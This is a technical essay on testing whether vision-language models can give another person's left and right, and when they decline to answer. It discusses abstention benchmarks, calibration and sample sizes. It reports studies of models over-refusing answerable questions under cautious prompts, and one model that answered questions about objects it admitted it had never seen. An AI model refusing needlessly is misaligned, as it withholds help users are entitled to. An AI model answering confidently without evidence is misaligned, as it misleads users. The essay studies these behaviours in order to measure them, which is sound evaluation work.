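Those angles are measured on the flat picture, where a small error can correspond to a large error in heading. If the camera is level with the middle of the person's body, their front arrow lies along a horizontal line in the picture whether they have turned 30° or 60°, and only its length changes. A test of physical instructions should therefore convert the aid's output to a heading on the floor and compare it with the true heading.

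The average heading error isn't enough to judge an aid either. If objects are spread evenly around a person, a heading error of e degrees reverses left and right for a fraction e/180 of them. An aid that is always wrong by 18° therefore has the same average error as one that is exact nine times out of ten and wrong by 180° the tenth time, and both would reverse 10% of the answers. But if the salt is 45° to one side of straight ahead, the first aid never reverses the answer, while the second still does so 10% of the time. The report should therefore list errors near 180° separately.

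To trace an error to its source, the tester can run the same questions under four conditions.

| Heading given to the model | What the result helps to show |
|---|---|
| None | how well the model does without the aid |
| The aid's estimate | how well the system does in use |
| The true heading | whether the model can use correct information |
| The true heading turned by 180° | how strongly the model relies on the aid |

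If the answers improve when the true heading replaces the estimate, the aid's estimates are causing some of the errors. If the answers stay wrong, the model may be identifying the wrong person, misplacing the object or failing to use the heading. If turning the heading by 180° reverses nearly every answer, the model relies on the aid so heavily that a similar error by the aid in a real kitchen would send the cook's hand the wrong way. Each condition should also include camera-frame questions, to check that the aid hasn't made correct answers wrong.

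## Testing whether a model knows when not to answer

Even with a good aid, a model will get questions about the cook's left and right that it shouldn't answer. It can then abstain, which means that it declines to give the direction and instead asks a question, requests another view or says that it can't tell. There are three reasons to do so:

- The evidence is missing. If a cupboard door hides everything except the top of the cook's round hat, the picture shows where the cook is but not which way they face. Video that may or may not be mirrored is another example.
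- The question doesn't name a frame. When the cook faces the camera, "Is the salt on the left?" has one answer for the picture and the opposite answer for the cook.
- The evidence is sufficient, but this particular model can't use it reliably. In the rotating-figure test by Prunty and colleagues, o3 did no better than guessing at some angles, although the pictures showed everything it needed.

When a question lacks the necessary evidence or doesn't name a reference frame, a tester can decide on the proper response once and use it for every model. A fixed answer key doesn't work when the reason to abstain is the model's own unreliability, because o3 may need to abstain on a picture that a better model should answer.

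The remedies differ too. Another view can supply missing evidence, and the user can say which frame they meant, but neither necessarily helps a model that misuses the evidence it already has. That model should decline to answer, or avoid direction words and say that the salt is next to the kettle.

### Hiding the evidence by degrees

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SpatialUncertain, a test that uses 240 computer-generated scenes. (A different group wrote *SpinBench*.) In one half of the test, the researchers place an object, such as a cabinet, between the camera and a target. They render each scene with and without that object and count the target's visible pixels in both images. If the target covers 2,000 pixels without the cabinet and 300 with it, its visibility is 15%. Below 5%, they treat the target as fully hidden.

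The questions cover whether the target is visible, where it is relative to another object, which of the two is nearer and which is larger. If the target is fully hidden, "Cannot determine" is the correct answer to every question except the one about visibility. If the target is partly hidden, the test includes only questions that human reviewers could answer from the picture.

The last column of the table is calculated from the study's figures for how often each model's abstentions were correct.

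| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6% | 42.0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0% | 45.5% | 13% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9% | 8.3% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% | 9% |
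| Random choice | 32.3% | 23.3% | |

GPT-4o abstained most often on unanswerable questions, but it also declined a quarter of the answerable ones, which explains much of its low score on them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often get better at abstaining by becoming more cautious overall, not by recognising which evidence is unreliable.

The last column suggests that this is only partly true. Every model abstained at least two and a half times as often when the target was hidden as when the question was answerable, so abstention did depend on the evidence. Gemini 3.0 Flash abstained on 51% of hidden-target questions and 9% of answerable ones, which means it still gave a definite answer to almost half of the questions about objects it could not see.

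Gemini 2.5 Flash often gave a definite answer even without the picture. On a smaller sample of the unanswerable questions, it abstained 56.0% of the time with the picture and 49.3% without it.

### Noticing that another view is needed

The other half of SpatialUncertain tests how models handle misleading evidence. The researchers take two objects of the same kind, such as two paintings, and move the camera toward one so that it looks larger relative to the other than it really is. The model has to say which object is physically wider or taller, or that they are the same size. "Perspective" here means the camera's. The questions are about object size, not another person's left and right, so the results show how models handle a misleading view but not whether they can tell when a person's frame of reference is in doubt.

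Two tasks test whether models can find a better view. In one, the model receives five pictures and chooses the one that would best support an answer. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 70.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In the other, the model starts with the misleading picture. It succeeds by giving the correct size relation, or by abstaining and then choosing the best of five views. GPT-5.4 succeeded only 28.5% of the time, slightly below the 30% expected from random choices.

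The difference comes mainly from how rarely GPT-5.4 noticed that it needed a better view and abstained. In the main test, it answered 15.6% of the misleading pictures correctly and abstained on 16.7%. If it did the same here, the remaining 12.9 points came from abstaining and then choosing the right view, so it chose correctly about 77% of the times it abstained.

However, some of the published scores on the combined task are hard to explain. InternVL3-8B gave the correct size relation for 29.0% of the misleading pictures in the main test. Under the stated rule, each of those should count as a success, but the model scored 0.0% on the combined task. Qwen2.5-VL-32B has a similar discrepancy. Either these models answered differently in the two tests or the scoring differed from the description, so the breakdown for GPT-5.4 is only an estimate.

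A model that requests another view can still give the wrong answer after it gets one. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 209 pictures in which the smaller of two objects on a wall looked larger. Adding a second view raised correct answers from 25% to 51%. Adding a depth map to the original picture raised them only to 33%, and increased the share of answers that followed the misleading appearance from 57% to 65%.

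### What caution costs

Telling a model to be careful is the easiest way to make it abstain more. Zhang and colleagues wrote a prompt that told the model to check whether the picture contained enough evidence and whether the viewpoint could be misleading, and to answer only if the picture passed both checks.

| Model | Prompt | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
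|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | standard | 66.2% | 8.4% |
| | cautious | 54.7% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | standard | 56.8% | 49.4% |
| | cautious | 50.4% | 52.7% |

With the cautious prompt, GPT-5-mini gained 22 points on unanswerable questions and lost 11.5 on answerable ones. If correct answers and correct abstentions count equally, the prompt raises the model's overall score only when more than about 34% of questions are unanswerable. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the threshold is about 66%. In SpatialUncertain, 22% of questions were unanswerable, so the prompt lowered both models' overall scores.

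Training worked better than prompting. After fine-tuning on similar questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 53.1% to 74.6% on answerable questions about hidden objects and from 69.3% to 94.7% on unanswerable ones. It also stopped following misleading appearances altogether, but it abstained on 86.2% of those pictures and gave the correct size relation for only 13.8%. These last two percentages are consistent with a set of just 29 questions.

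### Questions for a robot in the home

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is about embodied question answering, where a robot answers questions about a home it has seen or can explore. The researchers first asked 50 people to watch videos filmed in homes and write questions for a robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% lacked information needed to answer them.

The AbstainEQA benchmark contains 1,636 questions that a robot should decline and 1,636 that it can answer. The table shows how often two of the six models abstained when they should have.

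| Why there is no answer | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects fit the description | what is on the white cabinet, when there are several | 3.7% | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| The information is unavailable | who put the vase on the table | 51.9% | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| The robot would have to touch something | what is inside a closed box | 25.1% | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| The question assumes something false | what a nonexistent teddy bear is made of | 13.2% | 39.7% | 94.2% |
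| The answer is a matter of taste | whether a painting is beautiful | 13.4% | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| All categories | | 22.2% | 42.8% | 91.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score of the six models. It did well when the information was plainly unavailable, but almost never abstained when a description fitted several objects. No model exceeded 10.6% in that category. AbstainEQA has no category for unnamed frames of reference, but this one is the closest, because in both cases the scene is visible and the words fit it in more than one way. Models that don't ask which cabinet someone means also seem unlikely to ask whose left an instruction refers to.

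AbstainEQA also shows that a model can score well on a test without the skill the test is meant to measure. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy with which Qwen2.5-VL-7B separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones from 59.6% to 86.5%. A version trained on the text alone also reached 86.5%, and a small text classifier reached 84.9%. Words such as "who" indicated which kind of question it was, so a model could learn when to abstain without looking at the home. Wu and colleagues had paired each answerable question with a reworded one, but it would be safer to keep the wording the same and change the picture.

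As in SpatialUncertain, prompts that led models to decline unanswerable questions also led them to decline answerable ones. One prompt raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined from 28.6% to 75.9%, but the share of its abstentions that were correct fell from 76.9% to 56.8%. With another prompt, a robot system that explores before it answers declined 99.5% of the unanswerable questions, but only about half of its abstentions were correct, the same share it would get by declining every question.

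The models in AbstainEQA date from 2025 or earlier. *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer ones in a similar setting. Its test, ActSpace-Bench, places a model at one viewpoint in a scanned room and lets it take up to 40 steps before it answers. The researchers made some questions unanswerable by removing every view of the object they asked about. In the table, coverage is the share of answerable questions that a model attempted.

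| Model | Coverage | Score on attempted questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 79.2% | 0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.3% | 67.5% | 15.9% | 61.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79.2% | 56.7% | 50.3% | 45.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.4% | 81.5% | 33.3% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 60.8% | 87.1% | 84.1% | 55.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 72.4% | 55.3% | 44.4% | 40.3% |

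Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score and never abstained. In 37.4% of its runs, it noted that it had never seen one of the objects but answered anyway. Liu and colleagues point out that this is rational, because declining an answerable question scores nothing and a guess might be right. Only 63 of the 962 questions were unanswerable, so if Claude had declined as many of them as GPT-6.1 Terra did and changed nothing else, its overall score would have risen by just 5.5 points.

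Much of GPT-6.1 Terra's low coverage was due to missing evidence rather than excessive caution. Models could keep only the starting picture and the eight most recent ones. When the relevant pictures were no longer available, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 71.1% of the questions and did well on the rest.

### Asking only when the question is unclear

If a question doesn't name a frame of reference, the model can ask the user which one they mean. Research on clarifying questions has mostly dealt with other kinds of ambiguity. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ClearVQA, which covers descriptions that fit several objects, questions too vague to show what the user wants, and spelling mistakes. When the model asks a clarifying question, GPT-4 plays the user and replies only "yes" or "no". That would be enough for an unnamed frame, since the model could ask,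 "Do you mean your own left?"

On a mix of clear and ambiguous questions, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 44% of the ambiguous ones, and 71% of its requests were justified. Jian and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older open model, to ask when a question was ambiguous and answer directly when it was clear. The trained model asked for clarification on 54% of the ambiguous questions, and 94% of its requests were justified.

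Asking for clarification also improved the trained model's answers. It scored 31.6 out of 100 on ambiguous questions when it had to answer directly and 37.9 when it could ask first. Some of that gain may come from the extra text about the picture. The model scored 33.3 when the researchers replaced the clarifying exchange with a caption, so the exchange added about 4.6 points beyond the caption.

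Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (*AMBISTEER*, 2026) looked for a way to get such behaviour from three models of about 8 billion parameters without retraining them. When a question was ambiguous, the model could ask what the user meant or answer for each possible meaning. The researchers combined a prompt with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to encourage a certain kind of response. The models then asked or listed the possibilities for 86.4% of ambiguous questions, but also for 66.3% of clear ones.

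The full AmbiSteer method adds a classifier that predicts whether a question is ambiguous. The vector makes asking more likely if the classifier predicts ambiguity and less likely otherwise. The rate of asking or listing fell to 17.0% on clear questions, where it is unnecessary, and to 73.6% on ambiguous ones. The share of all questions that the models handled appropriately rose from 59.0% to 77.0%. On the ClearVQA questions, most of the remaining errors occurred when the classifier misjudged whether a question was ambiguous.

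Listing the possibilities works only if the model gets each one right. When people checked responses to 50 ambiguous questions per model, they found that 9 to 16 of each model's responses correctly covered several meanings but made factual errors about the picture. In the salt example, a model would make a similar error if it said the salt was "on the right of the picture, which is also the cook's right" when the cook faces the camera.

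When the user doesn't name a frame, Chen and colleagues' model works out the direction in both frames and chooses one instead of asking. A wrong choice sends a robot to the wrong object. A model that gives spoken directions can reduce this risk by saying which frame it has used.

### Recognising unreliable answers

To test whether a model abstains where it is unreliable, the tester needs ordinary, answerable questions. The tester asks each question twice, first requiring an answer and then allowing the model to abstain. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right at a certain heading difference when it has to answer. If it then abstains on 40 at random, it will still be right on about half of the other 60. If it instead abstains on 40 it would have got wrong, it will be right on 50 of the other 60, or 83%. The increase in accuracy shows how well the model can tell its right answers from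 its wrong ones.

Asking a model how confident it is may not help. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), models gave separate confidence scores for what they saw and for their reasoning. The researchers varied parts of the written reasoning and measured how much the scores changed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the visual score barely changed in about 64% to 73% of comparisons. After training meant to make the scores more accurate, this rose to 70% to 79%, so the visual score depended even less on the written reasoning.

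Repeating the question doesn't reliably expose errors either, because models often give the same wrong answer with high confidence, according to *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* (2026). The study's method uses a separate program to locate both objects in the picture and checks the model's answer against their positions. This works for directions from the camera's viewpoint, but to check the cook's left, the program would also need to know which way the cook is facing. An error there could make it approve an answer that reverses left and right.

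Asking a related question from another position is more useful than repeating the same one. ActSpace-Bench includes pairs such as standing at the table facing the door, then standing at the door facing the table. Anything on the left from one position must be on the right from the other. After exploring on their own, the Claude and GPT models gave contradictory answers to between 10% and 37% of these pairs, compared with at most 2.9% of linked questions about distance. Each contradiction means at least one answer is wrong, so testers can detect these errors without an answer key. But a model can be consistently wrong, so a low contradiction rate doesn't prove that its directions are correct.

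### Combining abstention with another person's viewpoint

No published test appears to check whether a model abstains when a question about another person's left and right can't be answered, although several come close. ActSpace-Bench has unanswerable questions and questions about other viewpoints, but no question is both. Its 64 unanswerable questions concern distances or directions from the starting point, and its imagined viewpoints belong to objects, not people. *SpatialToM* (2026) tests whether a model can identify the picture that preserves another person's left-right relations, but its sample questions all have definite answers.

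*Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes DORI, a test of 33,656 questions about the orientation of objects and people. Every question includes "Cannot be determined" as an option, which is the correct answer when an object has no clear front or the picture contains too little evidence. This is the closest precedent for hiding a person's facing direction, but the main results don't include a separate score for the questions where "Cannot be determined" is correct.

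A combined test could use the cook and the salt. In every picture, the salt is on the right. The cook faces either the same way as the camera (a shared view) or toward the camera (an opposed view). A cupboard door is either closed or open in front of the cook, and when open it hides all but the top of the cook's hat. One version of the question is "From the cook's point of view, is the salt on the left or the right?" The other is "Is the salt on the left or the right?"

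| Cook's facing direction | View | Frame | Proper response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | shared | the cook's | answer "right" |
| Visible | opposed | the cook's | answer "left" |
| Hidden | shared or opposed | the cook's | request another view or ask which way the cook faces |
| Visible | shared | unnamed | answer "right" |
| Visible | opposed | unnamed | ask whose left and right the user means, or give both answers |
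| Hidden | shared or opposed | unnamed | ask whose left and right the user means, or give the side of the picture and say that the cook's side is unclear |

When a user doesn't specify a frame of reference, the model doesn't always need to ask. If the cook and the camera share a view, "right" is the same for the picture and the cook, so asking would waste the user's time. If the image doesn't show which way the cook is facing, it makes sense to ask which frame the user means before requesting another view, because a user who means a side of the picture doesn't need one.

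The table covers eight combinations, since each row for a hidden cook stands for two. Five of the eight call for abstention, so a model that always abstained would get those five right if any kind of abstention counted. A tester therefore has to check what the model asks for. With that check, a model that always requested another view would be right on two combinations, and one that always asked whose left and right the user meant would be right on three. A model that always answered in the camera frame would be right on two.

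Scoring the items in pairs makes these shortcuts even less useful. *Dr. No* (2026) reports dual accuracy, which gives credit only if a model answers a solvable question and abstains on its unsolvable counterpart. Here, the items in a pair could share the same wording but show the cook in only one picture, or share the same picture but name the reference frame in only one question. A model that uses only the wording fails the first kind of pair, and one that uses only the picture fails the second.

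The test also needs questions that specify the camera's point of view. The answer to these is "right" in every picture, even when the door hides the cook, so they would identify a model that abstains whenever it can't see a face.

The answer key should accept more than one reply when the frame is unnamed. *FoREST* (2025), a text-based test, records every frame that fits a description and every answer that follows. The COMFORT test showed that models tend to assume the camera frame, so "on the right of the picture" should count as correct for an opposed view, but "right" alone should not, because the cook could take it as an instruction.

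For computer-generated pictures, the tester can check that the cook's facing direction is hidden by rendering the scene with the cook facing each way and confirming that the two pictures are identical. For photographs, several people should guess which way the cook faces. If they do better than chance, the picture contains a clue. The tester could also close the door in steps, as Zhang and colleagues did with visibility, and compare how far open it must be for the model to answer with how far open it must be for people to tell which way the cook faces.

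A model could still pass the opposed items with the swap rule, so the test should include intermediate angles, which also make it much harder to decide whether to ask. Suppose the cook has turned 60° clockwise and the salt is 45° to one side of the cook's straight ahead. The salt then appears on the right of the picture whether it is on the cook's left or right. If it is on the cook's right, both frames give the same answer and the model should reply without asking. If it is on the cook's left, the frames conflict and the model should ask. A model can't tell these cases apart without working out the cook's left and right, which is the ability being tested. A model that is poor at perspective taking will therefore also be poor at judging when an unnamed frame matters, and would do better to name the frame in every answer.

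When the model asks an appropriate question, the tester should supply the reference frame or the extra view and then score the direction the model gives, because a model can ask whose left the user means and still send the cook's hand the wrong way.

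## Setting the accuracy a model needs before it gives a direction

A model needs a confidence threshold for answering questions about left and right, because it will sometimes send the cook's hand the wrong way if it answers them all and is useless if it always abstains. The threshold should depend on how much harm a wrong direction would do and how much trouble it would be for the user to go without a direction.

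### The decision rule

Let W be the cost of a wrong direction and A the cost of abstaining, with no cost for a right direction. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering costs (1 − p)W on average, while abstaining always costs A. Answering is cheaper when (1 − p)W < A, which means

p > 1 − A/W

If a wrong direction is 20 times as bad as abstaining, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 95%. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, applying the rule only requires knowing whether the chance is above the threshold, not its exact value. If the threshold is 80%, for example, the model should answer whether the chance is 88% or 96%.

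How bad a mistake is compared with asking a question depends on the instruction. A cook who reaches the wrong way for the salt loses a few seconds. If that is twice as bad as having to answer a question, the threshold is 50%, and the model might as well guess between the two sides. If there is a hot pan on the other side and W is 200 times A, the threshold is 99.5%.

The model can still be wrong after the user answers its question. If that happens with probability e, the expected loss from asking is A + eW, and the threshold falls to 1 − A/W − e. With W = 20A and a 3% error rate after the reply, the threshold is 92%.

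The accuracy threshold depends on the consequences of errors, not on how well people do. The students Surtees and colleagues tested got 7.3% of left-right questions wrong when the figure faced them, so they would have missed a 95% threshold at that angle.

A test's scoring can use the same penalties. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 95%, the model loses 19 points for a wrong answer. This matches W = 20A because a wrong answer scores 20 points less than a right one, and "I don't know" scores one point less. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined mark answers only as right or wrong, so guessing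 can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Penalties in training have a similar effect. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), each fixed penalty trains a model for only one threshold. The earlier method TruthRL penalized a wrong answer as much as it rewarded a right one, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. That threshold might be acceptable for directions about the salt but not about the hot pan.

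Stating the threshold in the prompt may not be enough. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) first tested the open model Gemma 27B without a threshold, and the model became more likely to abstain than to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. When the prompt specified a threshold, the model gave its own confidence too little weight relative to that threshold. A separate program that compares the confidence score with the threshold would avoid this problem, if the score is reliable.

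### Coverage, error and calibration

In selective prediction, a system can decline to answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the probability that a system answers, and selective risk as its average loss on the questions it does answer. If all errors count equally, selective risk is the error rate on answered questions, so a model that answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 of those wrong has 80% coverage and 5% selective risk.

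That 5% error rate is an average, but the decision rule applies to each question. The 40 errors could be 7 among 700 easy questions and 33 among 100 hard ones. In that case, the model should have abstained on the hard questions, even though its overall rate looks acceptable.

To apply the rule to single questions, a system needs a calibrated confidence score, meaning that answers with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the scores are only estimates. A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into bands by confidence. A band with 90% average confidence and 70% accuracy has a gap of 20 points.

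Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful confidence score. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has no calibration error, but its score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well a score separates them. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the score is no help.

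### How well confidence works on spatial questions

*Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* tested confidence scores on questions about relations such as left, right, above and below. For BLIP-2, an older model, a score based on its stated confidence and its agreement across five prompts had an AUROC of 0.503. A score that also used the objects' detected positions reached 0.674. With that second score, the strictest reported setting kept only 38 of 312 answers, and 84.3% of those were right. All the questions used the camera's viewpoint.

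Newer models can be well calibrated on some visual tasks. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about events in videos. Its expected calibration error was 0.018. Accepting only answers above a confidence threshold lowered the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, with 63.7% of questions answered. Ortiz then cut the number of video frames from as many as 18 to six. Median confidence stayed at 0.9, but the same threshold kept errors at about 9%, and the share of questions answered fell to 53.7%. The confidence scores must therefore have reflected some of the lost information, although Ortiz takes the unchanged median as evidence that the model does not know when it lacks information.

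*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), however, tested six prompting methods on four multimodal models and found that the models often gave wrong answers a confidence of 95% or more.

An average can also hide poor calibration on some questions. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-VL-8B could judge common ground, or shared understanding, between two people with different maps. Adding both maps to the text of the conversation lowered the model's overall calibration error from 0.249 to 0.174, but raised the error from 0.235 to 0.403 when the correct answer was "no".

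Splitting the results by correct answer exaggerates overconfidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model that answers "yes" with 80% confidence will look badly overconfident on the 20% of cases where the correct answer is "no". Splitting the results by something known beforehand, such as the heading difference, is fairer. None of these studies does that for questions about another person's left and right.

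### Why one overall score misleads

Suppose a model is right 98% of the time at small heading differences and 60% of the time at all others. Its overall score depends on the share of questions with small differences.

| Share of questions at small heading differences | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 90.4% |
| 93% | 95.3% |

The model is the same in every row. With a threshold of 95%, it should answer at small heading differences and abstain at larger ones. It would never answer if the threshold were applied to either of the first two scores, and it would answer at every heading difference if the third were used.

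Testers need to check the threshold separately for each angle, body side and mirror condition, because a good average could hide errors on mirrored video or a weakness with left hands like the one in *SOMA*.

### How many questions a test needs

If a model's true error rate is e, its chance of answering all n independent questions correctly is (1 − e)ⁿ. For an error rate of 5%, this chance drops below 5% at n = 59. So 59 correct answers out of 59 show, at 95% confidence, that the model's error rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 correct answers out of 299.

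A good model can easily fail such a strict test. One that is right 98% of the time has only a 30% chance of getting 59 out of 59. A longer test can allow some errors and still support the same conclusion.

| Errors allowed | Questions needed to support an error rate below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 4 | 181 |

With 181 questions and up to four errors allowed, the same model would pass about 70% of the time. The tester has to choose both numbers in advance, because adding questions until the model passes makes a lucky pass more likely.

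Testing each condition separately takes more questions. Five ranges of heading difference, two body sides, and mirrored or ordinary video make 20 conditions, or 1,180 questions at 59 each. If the true error rate were exactly 5% in all 20, about one condition would still pass by luck on average. Requiring the model to answer 117 questions without an error in each condition would keep the chance that any condition passes by luck below 5%.

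These numbers assume that the questions are independent, but questions about ten pictures of the same kitchen aren't. If the model mistakes a jar for the salt in one picture, it will probably do so in the others. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, resamples related questions as a group. It warns that treating repeated answers to one question as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

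*CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a model's answers about one scene depend on each other. Five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, saw a scene from one side and answered questions about the same objects from other viewpoints. The study compared their runs of correct answers with the runs expected if errors were independent. On a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means the longest runs possible at that accuracy, the models averaged 0.40 for computer-generated scenes and 0.28 for real rooms. All the questions about a scene were in one prompt, which may have strengthened this dependence.

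Suppose a test has 60 pictures, made up of six kitchens with ten variants each, and errors within a kitchen have a correlation ρ of 0.5. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent items is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of pictures and m is the number of variants per kitchen, which gives about 11 here. From a perfect score on 11 independent items, a tester can conclude only that the error rate is below about 24%. For the number 59 to apply to matched sets of flipped and turned pictures, the test needs 59 different scenes.

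The usual margin-of-error formula is also unsuitable here because it gives a margin of zero whenever a model makes no errors, even on a test of only three questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

### Several directions in a row

Exercise coaching and repairs take many steps. If each of ten directions has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599). For a 95% chance that all ten are right, each one needs to be right about 99.5% of the time. Supporting that level of accuracy would take 585 independent questions answered without a mistake.

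Errors within a session may not be independent. If the phone stays in place and the model misjudges whether its video is mirrored, every direction could be wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, 95% of learners would get ten correct directions and 5% would get ten wrong ones. The error rate per direction is the same as with independent errors, but the harm falls on fewer people.

Asking a question is also more worthwhile when errors share a cause. Suppose that asking once whether the video is mirrored would settle all ten directions. The model then incurs A once to avoid the risk of ten errors, so the threshold for answering without asking rises to 1 − A/(10W), which is 99.5% when W = 20A.

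### Errors that are confident and repeated

A common way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. This works if the model's errors are scattered. But a model that reads left and right from the picture will make the same egocentric error every time, so its answers will agree even when they are wrong.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated errors in text-only models. An error counted as self-consistent if 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. A detection method based on disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Larger models made far fewer of the other errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

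In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of the text model Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of four-option science questions, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model.

Evidence from spatial tasks also points to systematic errors. In *CVT-Bench*, 74% to 82% of the models' wrong answers about quarter turns in computer-generated scenes matched the simpler relation for no turn or a half turn, while only 4% to 8% matched an equally wrong alternative. Vellamcheti and colleagues found this preference in all five models.

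A second model can catch some errors that the first one repeats. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently made the same error on a factual question, the larger Llama3.1-70B also consistently made it only 9.6% of the time. Two models are more likely to share a mistake about left and right, since most models in the COMFORT test preferred the camera frame.

Moving the camera to the other side of the counter is a better check for egocentric errors, because a model that uses the camera frame will give contradictory answers. Zhang and colleagues, who built SpatialUncertain, found such contradictions about size in real photographs. GPT-5-mini changed its answer about which of two objects was larger for 30 of 35 pairs, each time choosing the one that looked larger.

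Other errors persist when the viewpoint changes. In *Consistent Yet Wrong*, Bhat and Yamasaki (2026) asked models for the distance between two objects from several viewpoints, and many models gave similar wrong answers from each one. A model that answers "left" whatever the picture shows would also be consistent from both sides of the counter.

Abstaining when confidence is low can lower accuracy where a model is weakest. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that relied on misleading cues, such as using gender to predict hair colour. Raising the confidence threshold improved average accuracy on all five datasets but reduced accuracy for the worst-performing group in the hair-colour data.

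Jones and colleagues explain this by giving each answer a margin, which equals the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. Abstaining at low confidence removes the answers with margins near zero. If more than half of a group's answers are wrong, the confident answers that remain can be wrong even more often. The researchers prove that this happens at every threshold when the margins are distributed symmetrically and meet a further condition, which holds for the bell curve, among others.

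A model that uses the camera frame resembles those classifiers, because its cue is reliable when the viewer faces the same way as the camera but misleading when the viewer faces the opposite way. Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to do well on their worst group, and raising the confidence threshold then improved accuracy for that group too. Computer-generated pictures would suit this approach because the tester knows which way every viewer faces.

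### Three policies on invented results

The numbers below are invented to show how abstention policies compare. A model answers 1,000 questions about the cook's left and right, and the tester records which answers have low confidence. In the opposed view, many of the model's errors come from using the camera's left and right instead of the cook's, so it makes them with high confidence.

| View | Right, confident | Right, low confidence | Wrong, confident | Wrong, low confidence | Accuracy |
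|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 744 | 40 | 8 | 8 | 98% |
| From the side | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| Opposed | 20 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 40% |

Under the first of three policies, the model answers every question. Under the second, it abstains whenever its confidence is low. Under the third, it abstains on all questions from the side and opposed views, regardless of confidence, because it scored below 95% on both in testing. A refusal is needless if the model would have answered correctly.

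| Policy | Coverage | Wrong directions | Error among answered | Needless refusals | Total cost if W = 20A | Total cost if W = 2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 96 | 9.6% | 0 | 1,920A | 192A |
| Abstain on low confidence | 88.2% | 68 | 7.7% | 90 | 1,478A | 254A |
| Abstain on failed conditions | 80% | 16 | 2.0% | 120 | 520A | 232A |

Always answering never makes the cook wait. It has the lowest penalty of the three when a wrong direction is penalized only twice as much as abstaining, but the highest when errors are penalized heavily.

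Abstaining on low confidence doesn't require knowing where the cook is facing, and it halves the errors in the shared view. But in the opposed view it removes only 10 of the 60 errors, along with 20 right answers. Accuracy on the opposed questions the model still answers drops from 40% to 29%. Accuracy also dropped for the worst group in the hair-colour data. Overall, more than three quarters of the answers withheld were right.

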